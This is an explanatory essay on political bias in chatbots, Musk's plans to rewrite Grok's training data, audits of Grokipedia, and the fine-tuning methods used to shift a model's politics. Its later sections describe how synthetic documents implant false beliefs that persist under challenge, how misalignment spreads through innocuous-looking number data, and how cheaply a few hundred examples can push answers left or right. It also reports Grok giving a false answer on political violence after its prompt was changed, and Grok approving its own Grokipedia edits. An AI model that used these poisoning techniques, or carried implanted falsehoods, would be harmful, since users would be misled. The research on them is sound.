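Two of xAI's competitors published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI wrote five differently slanted questions on each of 100 topics and graded the answers for bias, to see whether the slant of a question affected them. Anthropic tested even-handedness with pairs of prompts that asked the model for opposing positions, so that graders could compare how well it served each side. Both companies also publish general rules for their models to follow, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution.

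The advantage of these programmes over Musk's complaint is that they define a fault before anyone looks for it, and someone else could repeat the test. They are closest to the standard of equal treatment and are a weaker test of whether the model has its facts right. Both also have a limitation that Timoneda identifies, because they vary the question but leave out what the user has revealed about himself earlier in the conversation.

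In his own experiment, Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations between systems from six developers and scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed that identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. He counted an answer that took no position as a refusal.

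On abortion the systems behaved very differently:

- OpenAI's GPT took a position for every kind of user and matched it to the user's own.
- Google's Gemma refused everyone.
- Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, though it did not adopt their views.
- Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

Every system agreed with the user about pineapple, so those that did not agree about abortion were capable of doing so. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whatever the user's view.

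GPT treats both sides of the abortion debate symmetrically, and users on both sides might well rate it as fair, but its answers repeat what each user already thinks. Gemma is just as even-handed, but its answers are uninformative. A paired-prompt test could miss Claude's unequal treatment, which appears only when the model has information about the person asking.

In its June 2026 comparison, the Washington Post used a different measure, sorting answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of cases. The other 43% of its answers were purely left-leaning, so none were purely right-leaning. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. For Arya, Gab's chatbot, left-leaning arguments outnumbered right-leaning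 ones by twelve to one.

This measure rewards a chatbot for presenting two sides, which suits a question such as whether taxes should rise but works poorly for the question about violence. An answer that made the case against both the left and the right would count as balanced even if it never mentioned that one side had killed several times as many people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 7% score therefore shows that it rarely argues one side, not that its answers are the most accurate.

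Other tests of Grok produced different results. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found little change under the new politics in Washington, with Grok the one noticeable exception. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. The results are compatible with the Post's if the Post's questions gave no hint of who was asking. Grok 4.3 may give left-leaning arguments to a stranger but agree with a user who has mentioned conservative views. Musk could cite the left-leaning arguments as proof that Grok still needs correcting, and his critics could cite the agreement with conservatives as proof that xAI has already gone too far.

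### The owner's case and the critics' case

Musk has a better case than the violence dispute suggests, because people already shape every company's model. Somebody at each company approves the guidelines that human raters follow, and Timoneda describes such guidelines as full of judgment calls about values. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan School of Information, says that users would benefit from knowing the companies' value systems.

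Other companies have also tried to correct a model's bias and got it wrong. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of female popes and black Nazis, because Google had adjusted it to avoid showing a white man every time a user asked for, say, a lawyer. Lee (2025), in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*, accepts that this was a clumsy attempt to make a model behave as its owner preferred. But he argues that Google could improve Gemini with better and more varied data, while a "non-woke" Grok would have to ignore some of what it had learned.

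Lee's argument is strong on vaccines and the 2020 election. However, his list of what an informed model will simply report also includes the claim that diversity programmes measurably benefit companies and societies, which is much more open to dispute. A conservative owner could fairly answer that Lee has included a political judgment in a list of facts.

An owner has good reason to want a chatbot that questions its sources, because reputable sources also make mistakes. Cato added and removed attackers responsible for 21 murders after readers and scholars criticised its first draft. Grok repeated a count that was four years out of date.

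Finally, Musk announced his plan publicly, so outsiders could save Grok's answers and compare them with later ones. Timoneda warns that whoever controls a system's alignment can change its political speech without notice. Such unannounced changes would be harder to detect. The advantage of Musk's announcement is limited, though, because he did not say which answers would change or in what direction.

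Critics mainly object that the standard in June 2025 was Musk's displeasure. He identified no error in Grok's figures and set no target for judging when the retraining had succeeded. His judgment about political violence was also unreliable that month. Andrei reports that Musk had blamed "the left" for the killing of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, and her husband. CSIS lists that killing as the only right-wing attack of the first half of 2025. Lee quotes an unnamed xAI worker who had already told Business Insider that the general idea seemed to be to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

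The prompt edits that followed support the critics. Under the early July 2025 instructions, Grok's answer to New York Times reporters was that the left had been associated with more incidents. Neither version of the CSIS data supports that for the period since 2016, so the correction replaced a badly dated but broadly accurate answer with a wrong one.

Musk's defenders are right that someone must choose, and on questions of value an owner who states his choice openly acts legitimately. But calling an answer false requires showing an error, and the errors here were small. Grok's answer needed a check on the dates of its statistics and a note that they covered only terrorism. xAI could have asked for both in two lines of the system prompt, without retraining Grok.

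### Whether competition keeps chatbots accurate

Williams gives a reason to worry less about an owner's preferences. In Hvylya's summary, he argues that social media and chatbots have very different incentives. Musk loses little by posting misinformation to admirers on X, but a chatbot that was as unreliable would lose users. Companies are pushed towards accuracy because they are competing to build the most capable systems for people of every political persuasion. It would also be hard to make a system that spreads conspiracy theories but is reliable on a vast range of other topics.

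His evidence comes mostly from Grok. He points to the antisemitic posts of July 2025, after which xAI had to retreat. Williams also finds Grokipedia generally reliable, at least compared with Musk's own posts. If Grok's fact-checks do match those of professionals, years of complaints from its owner have not ruined it for fact-checking.

These examples fit his argument, but they do not show that competition was the cause. A chatbot that praises Hitler causes a public scandal, but an altered answer about political violence is much harder to notice because few users will look up the CSIS data. Users who never learn that an answer is wrong have no reason to switch to another chatbot.

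Half of the answers from Gab's chatbot, Arya, in the Post's test were purely left-leaning, though Gab has little reason to please liberals. If chatbots stayed close to the mainstream because they compete for a broad audience, Arya should have moved well away from it. Shared training data, or the difficulty of changing what a model learned from that data, explains its answers better. Those obstacles could shrink as retraining gets cheaper, whatever users want.

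Competition may even make chatbots less accurate. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and Timoneda describes how training on their preferences teaches models to agree with users. People choosing between chatbots may have a similar preference. In his experiment, Grok accommodated climate sceptics more than the other systems did, which could please those users while making the product less accurate.

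Williams's argument is most convincing for large and obvious distortions, especially those that would also make a model less useful for work. It is less convincing for a modest shift on a few political questions, which is the kind of change an owner is most likely to want. Williams concedes that the present situation may be temporary.

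## Rewriting the training corpus

Musk's most ambitious promised change is to rewrite Grok's training text, a plan he has described only in outline. Grok would read a page, mark what is true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected version. xAI would then train a model on the corrected pages. What that model learned would depend on choices Musk has not specified.

### From a page to a training run

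Suppose the page repeats the incident counts that Grok quoted in June 2025, with the same wrong starting year. The rewriting model has to split the page into claims and judge each one, either from what it learned in training or by searching for documents to compare. A careful rewrite would keep the numbers, mark the starting year as false and add that the database covers only terrorism. A model instructed to distrust the media could mark the whole tally as partly true and add a paragraph of doubts about who compiled it. Both rewrites would fit Musk's description. The political slant of the result depends on the instruction and the choice of evidence, and xAI has published neither.

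xAI can then add the new page to the corpus alongside the old one or replace the old one with it. If xAI keeps both, the model trains on both versions, and the old claim may also appear on hundreds of other sites. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which models resolved such conflicts by favouring claims that appeared more often or sources that looked trustworthy. One corrected article would probably have less influence than a hundred uncorrected ones, unless xAI repeated it many times during training.

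Replacement avoids that contest and is closer to what Musk announced, which included deleting errors. But a chatbot that has never read the mainstream account of a dispute will be bad at explaining or rebutting that account.

The last step is training. Musk's phrase "retrain on that" could mean pretraining a new model from scratch or continuing to train an existing one. Continuing takes far less compute, but it starts from weights that the old text has already shaped.

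### What the rewriting would cost

A rough cost estimate requires only a price and a quantity. SpaceXAI's developer page *Grok 4.5* lists a price of $2 per million tokens the model reads and $6 per million it writes. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

A million articles of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens. Reading them would cost $2,000 and writing new versions of the same length would cost $6,000, for a total of $8,000. A pretraining corpus is much bigger. xAI does not publish the size of its corpus, but Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. Rewriting that many tokens at the same rates would cost about $120 million, roughly a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 cost to train.

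Those sums cover rewriting without much checking. Musk said Grok uses "heavy inference" on each page, so it presumably writes out its reasoning before rewriting the page and may also read other sources. The table includes the cost of both, assuming that reasoning costs as much per token as any other output.

| Work done for each 1,000-token page | A million pages | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
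| Read it and write a new version of equal length | $8,000 | $120 million |
| Also write 4,000 tokens of reasoning | $32,000 | $480 million |
| Also read 10,000 tokens of other sources | $52,000 | $780 million |

xAI would pay less than this, because it runs its own computers and a list price normally includes a profit. It could also use a smaller model, or rewrite only what matters politically. In the main corpus of OLMo 3, about 6% of documents leaned left or right. If the same share held here and those documents were of average length, the simplest version of the job would cost about $7 million.

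Time is a bigger obstacle for outsiders than for xAI, because SpaceXAI limits each customer to 50 million tokens a minute. At that rate, rewriting a million articles would take about 40 minutes, and rewriting 15 trillion tokens would take about fourteen months. Almost any organisation could afford to rewrite an encyclopedia. Rewriting a whole corpus is possible, but it is a job for a large laboratory.

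### Gains and losses from training on rewritten text

Developers already rewrite training text, though to make training more efficient rather than to correct bias. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a small model rephrase web pages in plainer styles, such as Wikipedia's. They then trained new models on a mixture of the original and rephrased pages, which made training about three times as fast. In 2025, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot rephrased text for its Kimi K2 model and compared the new passages with the originals to check that the meaning had not changed.

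Musk's method would have to drop that last check, since its purpose is to change the meaning. The gains from rephrasing therefore show that models learn well from text that another model has reworded, but they are weak evidence of whether a model becomes more accurate when the rewriting also changes the facts.

The best-known warning about training models on model-written text is now mainly of historical interest. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that they had fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the cycle. Each generation predicted the original text less well. Rare content disappeared first, because a model tends to under-produce text it assigns a low probability, which leaves even less of it in the next model's training data. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture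 produced a list of jackrabbits. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the collapse depends on discarding the old data. When they instead added each generation's text to all the earlier data, the errors stayed bounded. Developers have since trained many capable models on filtered synthetic text mixed with human writing.

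A single pass of Musk's rewriting would be safer than Shumailov's loop because the model works from the original page. Rare content is still at risk, but for a different reason. A local dispute or an obscure study may appear on only one page, and the model may delete it as an error if it finds no support elsewhere. The risk grows if each new Grok rewrites the corpus for the next one and the originals are not kept.

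### How firmly invented documents take hold

An owner who wants to change one answer can avoid most of this work by having a model write thousands of new documents that treat the preferred answer as true, instead of correcting every page that supports the old one.

Slocum and colleagues tested how well that works. They wrote 24 false facts, ranging from the plausible (a golfer's decision in 2022) to the absurd (gravity following an inverse cube law). Each fact had a background story of several paragraphs that placed it in a consistent world. A model turned the story into varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and then revised them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

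They measure "belief" by whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They asked a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F to program a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The implanted temperature carried over into tasks like these. In a four-turn debate, a second model pointed out contradictions the false fact caused. The trained models mostly held their position, and some argued back with details from the invented documents.

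Training was less effective at instilling absurd claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

For comparison, the researchers had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the best one. The prompted model also used the false fact in its tasks, but it often gave the fact up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make prompted beliefs hold up better by training a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the fact placed in the prompt. That worked better than prompting alone, but the model still gave up the belief more easily in a long argument than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

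In July 2025, a user might have persuaded Grok to drop a claim that came from its prompt. That would be harder if Grok had been trained on thousands of documents repeating the claim, because training changes the model's weights.

The documents are also cheap to write. At Grok 4.5's list price, 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each cost $120, and the total would stay under $1,000 even after a few rounds of revision, excluding the cost of training.

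The false claim that the left has killed more people than the right since 2016 would resemble the facts that were easier to implant, because it contradicts reports of recent events rather than basic knowledge of the world. But it also conflicts with much else that a model has learned, including the death tolls of particular attacks. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and caution that larger systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about values, may behave differently. Musk's complaint about Grok is mostly about such a system of beliefs.

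### Whether a model can correct its own teachers

Grok's answers about political violence are based on training with the same text that Musk considers full of garbage. If errors in that text made Grok's answers wrong, they would also affect the model that is supposed to find the mistakes. If Grok treated the casualty figures as sound in June 2025, it would presumably mark them as true when rewriting the corpus. To get a different result, xAI would have to tell the model which sources to discount, and the correction would then come from xAI rather than from Grok's reasoning.

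The best reply is that readers can find errors without clean sources. They can notice that sources disagree, that totals don't add up, or that a footnote doesn't support its sentence. Historians who grew up on bad textbooks have used archives to correct them. Anyone who opened the data behind Grok's misdated figures, for example, would notice the wrong starting year, whatever they had read before. A model that can search, calculate and compare documents can do much of this checking, and faster than people can.

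I find this convincing for dates, sums and quotations, where something outside the model's memory can settle the matter.

It is much weaker for emphasis and wording, the subject of many of Musk's complaints, because no archive can show whether "far-right" is a fair label.

More computing does not replace outside evidence either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons before it answers, and tried four ways of making it think longer and more critically. None consistently weakened the false beliefs. When the model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and newer models may do better, but "heavy inference" on a page could produce a longer defence of the model's existing beliefs.

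### Grokipedia as a specimen

Nobody outside xAI has seen a rewritten training corpus, and the closest public equivalent is Grokipedia. At the September 2025 event where Musk described the rewriting method, the investor David Sacks suggested publishing Grok's corrected knowledge under that name. In *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, Paoli (2025) quotes Musk as saying that even version 0.1 was better than Wikipedia.

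Musk explained on a podcast on 31 October how his team had made Grokipedia. According to *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), they told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using whatever else it could find on the public internet.

Grokipedia changed very little in many of the articles it adapted from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, within three days of its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers split the articles from both encyclopedias into overlapping chunks, converted each chunk into numbers that represent its meaning, and compared the results. Articles with the notice had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, where 1 means identical, and the others averaged 0.77.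 Some articles without the notice also contained copied text. For example, one on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok rewrote articles on contested subjects most heavily. Among 2,056 articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, and their average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. Grok also rewrote Wikipedia's highest-rated articles more often than its short and unfinished ones. An effort to repair the worst pages first should have produced the opposite pattern, although the best articles also tend to cover prominent subjects, where an editor would naturally start.

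Each step of Musk's plan has produced visible errors. In a review published by PolitiFact, Tuquero found that Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist copied Wikipedia's and added one line, which said that her father had died in May 2021. The line cited a 2017 ranking of rock songs that did not mention his death. Grokipedia's article titled "Monday" was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but omitted all 22 references. PolitiFact later withdrew another of the review's examples because Grokipedia had been right.

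Grokipedia's sources also differed from Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both encyclopedias' citations against Wikipedia editors' reliability ratings of frequently discussed outlets. Outlets rated generally reliable supplied 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while those rated generally unreliable supplied 2.9% and 5.4%, respectively. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, though each made up a tiny fraction of its citations.

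Musk would object that this comparison relies on Wikipedia's editors, whose judgment he disputes. The researchers therefore repeated it with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites, and got a similar result. He might also reject the experts behind those ratings, and neither list covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

Researchers disagree about whether Grokipedia cites academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports the opposite in a later check of 200 core topics, from September 2026. In 88% of the matched pairs, academic sources made up a smaller share of the citations in Grokipedia's article than in Wikipedia's. The two counts differ in their articles, dates and methods. The later one compares articles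 on the same subject and classifies all their citations, so it is the better guide to what happens when Grok rewrites an important article.

The reply to the circularity problem relies on outside evidence, but some of Grokipedia's evidence came from Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to users' shared conversations with the chatbot. One is cited for a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, and that conversation begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by February 2026 most suggested edits also came from Grok, which then approved them.

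### What the 2026 audits measured

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government around the world. Four language models, including Grok 4, rated each article on a five-step scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. All four rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's.

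| Model that rated the articles | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

The four models' ratings of bias varied widely and were identical in only 24% of cases, but all four models rated the same encyclopedia as less neutral. No human raters checked the ratings. The models' instructions defined neutrality in terms similar to Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. But when the researchers removed the definition for 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

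Vlahos and colleagues examined whom the bias favours by giving each politician the ideology scores that political scientists had assigned to his or her party. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia slightly favoured the latter group. That gives some support to Musk's complaint about Wikipedia, as does a 2024 Manhattan Institute report, described by Paoli, which found warmer language around prominent left-leaning American politicians. But the rewriting made ideology matter more to how articles portrayed politicians. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, compared with only 6% in Wikipedia's.

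Grok, the model behind Grokipedia, rated Grokipedia slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. This bears on the circularity problem because it shows that Grok could still detect a slant in its own text despite its training. xAI could have used Grok to reject slanted articles before publishing them, but it either did not or used a different standard.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* describes a different pattern. Its researchers compared biographies of American politicians in February and November 2026. For each sentence, a classifier estimated whether the author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In February, 89% of Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats, the figure was only 53%, and their average did not change.

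The politicians' voting records explain the result. The researchers had left–right scores for 1,022 of them, based on votes in Congress. More conservative politicians had biographies that seemed more conservative in both encyclopedias, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (0.437) as on Wikipedia (0.210). Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies were further left for the most liberal Democrats and further right for moderate ones, so the shifts cancelled out. Grok may be describing each politician as that politician's supporters would.

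Part of this could be an artefact of the classifier, which cannot reliably distinguish an article that takes a conservative's side from one that describes conservative positions in more detail. Grokipedia's sentence about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, does seem to take his side. It introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia says that he signed an abortion law.

The same researchers checked whether the changes reflected Musk's personal interests. Republicans' biographies had moved right by 0.172 in 27 races where his political committee had spent at least $100,000, and by 0.156 in 31 comparable races where it had spent nothing. The difference could easily be due to chance.

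The two audits differ less than they first seem to. Vlahos and colleagues assessed whether articles were favourable and covered many countries, while the American study assessed whose side the author seemed to be on, but both found that ideology affects Grokipedia's portrayals more than Wikipedia's. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), an earlier comparison summarised by Vlahos and colleagues, examined the introductions of 395 pairs of articles and found similar framing on most subjects. The exception was American politics, where Grokipedia's introductions included more praise and less controversy.

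The Grokipedia articles on politicians that Vlahos and colleagues examined shrank from an average of 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2, so the citation counts from October 2025 may be out of date. The stretching, however, persisted after a partial rewrite in March 2026, and in November the average shifts for the same politicians were almost unchanged.

### Whether xAI trained Grok on it

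No source shows that xAI has trained any version of Grok on Grokipedia. Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" when he launched it in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but SpaceXAI mentions only new datasets in science, engineering and mathematics. The next large model, Grok 5, was still unreleased in early December 2026. The training data Musk has announced for it are 25 years of SpaceX's records, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

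Grok may have been trained on some of Grokipedia anyway. The encyclopedia is on the public web, where other AI systems already find and cite it, and a developer who collects web pages for training will include it unless someone filters it out. But it would be a small part of the training data. Even if every article at launch had been as long as those on the politicians, at 15,500 words, the whole encyclopedia would have held about 18 billion tokens, a little over a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token corpus. To shift Grok's politics with it, xAI would probably have to repeat it many times during pretraining or use it in a later, smaller round of training.

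## Shifting political answers by fine-tuning, and what else shifts

An owner can use that later, smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, without changing the corpus. He trains the finished model further on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the answers he wants. Researchers have shifted chatbots' scores on political questionnaires this way since 2023, at first for less than $300. Shifting only the answers the owner had in mind is much harder.

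### One question, two kinds of training

In June 2025, Grok answered a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. An owner might want the chatbot to name the left. The counts of attacks and deaths do not support that answer, but the training works the same way for true and false answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer writes a question with the wanted answer and trains the model to predict that answer token by token, as in pretraining. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the decisive word "left" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that word is 2.30. Raising the probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.51. A single example would teach the model little more than one sentence, so the developer adds paraphrases, follow-up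 questions and related subjects.

Preference training gives the model both an answer to copy and one to avoid, while supervised fine-tuning gives it only an answer to copy. *PoliTune* (2024) describes one way to produce these pairs of answers. Its researchers had Llama 3 70B write a question that a partisan post would answer, and then a reply from the other party's point of view. They trained two smaller open models on the results. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) explains that the model learns to favour one viewpoint and move away from the other.

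A common method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives its loss, which written out in full is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

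- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to question $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
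- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. A larger value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the preferred answer $y_w$ names the left, the rejected answer $y_l$ names the right, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the model is identical to its reference copy, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.693. After some training, the log-ratio of the preferred answer has risen to +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as before. The log-ratio of the rejected answer has fallen to −3, making it about a twentieth as likely as before. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, which multiplied by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss is now 0.474.

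No term in the formula measures truth or balance. If the developer swaps the two answers, the same arithmetic pushes the model the other way. The loss also depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same 0.474, although the model has become less likely to write either answer. The lost probability moves to other answers, which may include a third that nobody chose.

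### How raters and other models pass on a lean

In the formula, $y_w$ is the answer that someone marked as better, usually by following a company's written guidelines. DPO uses that choice directly in the loss. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses raters' choices to train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO as a simpler alternative that doesn't need a reward model.

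Developers usually fit the reward model's scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals $\sigma(\text{A's score} - \text{B's score})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If raters split evenly between an answer that cites the CSIS figures and one that dwells on doubts about them, the two answers get equal scores. If the company then adds a guideline against relying on legacy media, and 80% of raters now choose the second answer, its score becomes 1.39 higher than the first's, the natural logarithm of 80 divided by 20.

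During training, the reward model scores each round of the chatbot's new answers in place of the raters. A reward model trained to give higher scores to answers that doubt the press may also give higher scores to doubtful answers on climate and immigration. xAI's instructions to its tutors about "woke ideology" could have affected Grok's weights this way. Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, had already listed biased rater instructions among the possible causes of ChatGPT's left lean.

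*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), a study of news text, notes that this loop needs fresh ratings at every step, whereas DPO avoids them. But ratings have become cheap because another model can supply them. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that generating and judging about 106,000 pairs of answers cost $1,068, or roughly a cent a pair. Those pairs concerned general helpfulness, but political ones of similar length would cost about the same. An AI rater's guidelines are a prompt, so one edit can change the ratings across the whole dataset.

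Distillation needs no raters, because the developer fine-tunes one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A student that learns to write like a left-leaning teacher will tend to give left-leaning answers. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reports Rozado's suggestion that ChatGPT's text spread its lean to other models in this way. Babuschkin's struggle to filter ChatGPT's responses out of Grok's training data fits that explanation. An owner can also use distillation to change a model's politics on purpose. Axios describes making a smaller model from a larger one with an ideological twist.

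Filtering out the political answers may not be enough to prevent this. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained GPT-4o on the numbers without the instruction. The new model gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions, especially when the question had the same format as the training data. Numbers from a model without the instruction had almost no such effect. Some numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, came up often in the training data, but a filter for political opinions would not have removed any of the numbers.

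### What a small dataset can do

Rozado made his first RightWingGPT, now of historical interest, in early 2023 by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model. The training data included 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. Another model rephrased the questions to enlarge the dataset. Computing for the trials, training and testing cost less than $300 in total. The resulting model leaned right on questionnaires he had kept out of the training data.

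For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), he repeated the work on a larger scale and added a third model, DepolarizingGPT, which he intended to be politically centrist. According to the University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political*, training the left-wing and right-wing versions cost about $2,000 in total. He trained the left-wing one on text from publications such as The New Yorker and the right-wing one on text from publications such as National Review.

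In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) shifted the answers of a newer model, GPT-4.1, with far less text. They had Claude answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, in right-leaning and left-leaning versions that didn't mention parties or politicians. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The points in the table are on a scale of 100.

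| Fine-tuned model | Training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| RightWingGPT, 2023 | 578 answers, enlarged by rephrasing the questions | Right of centre on new questionnaires |
| LeftWingGPT, 2024 | 34,434 passages, 7.6 million tokens | Further left on four questionnaires |
| RightWingGPT, 2024 | 31,848 passages, 6.8 million tokens | Further right on four questionnaires |
| DepolarizingGPT, 2024 | 14,293 passages, 17.1 million tokens | Closer to the centre on average |
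| GPT-4.1, right-leaning economics, 2026 | 200 answers | 19 points to the right on other subjects |
| GPT-4.1, left-leaning economics, 2026 | 200 answers | 17 points to the left on other subjects |
| GPT-4.1, right-leaning business advice, 2026 | 62 answers | 14 points to the right on other subjects |

Fine-tuning can take little computing power, even for larger open models. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a contest to detect evasive political answers, reports fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights in under 18 minutes on a single chip. The method adjusted only a small set of added weights, as most researchers now do when they want to limit the computing power needed.

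*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often changed a model's score on that questionnaire significantly, whatever the content of the training data, so a changed score is weak evidence that a model has absorbed the politics of that data. Rozado's and Graham's results are stronger evidence because opposite data moved the models in opposite directions. But Graham and colleagues' models moved only slightly on an outside test based on opinion surveys, where the partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

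### Training towards a simulated citizens' assembly

An owner could let a representative group of citizens choose the target. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simulated group in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 373 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which of two states was preferable. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens, each with an age, occupation, income and home state drawn from US census data, and each citizen voted.

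They then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,196 of these questions. If four of six citizens chose option A, training pushed the model towards giving A a probability of two thirds. Training on vote shares preserves how divided the assembly was, which training on only the winning option would lose. A second term in the loss kept the model's internal activity on general text close to the original model's, to protect its other abilities.

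Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 test questions. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the model's political bias was visibly lower on a chart that places models among simulated politicians. But the test questions came from the same pool of 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the 90.6% mostly measures agreement on new comparisons between familiar options. It is weaker evidence of how the model would discuss immigration with a user.

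The assembly also shows how a political choice can enter through the instructions. Each simulated citizen was a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, regardless of the rest of the profile, and none was an independent. The prompt told the model not to assume far-left views when playing a Democrat and not to assume moderate views when playing a Republican. These instructions may have been meant to offset the model's tendency to play everyone as fairly liberal, but they treated the two parties differently. The simulated citizens also answered alone, without the debate real citizens would have had before voting.

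### R1 1776, an announced political retraining

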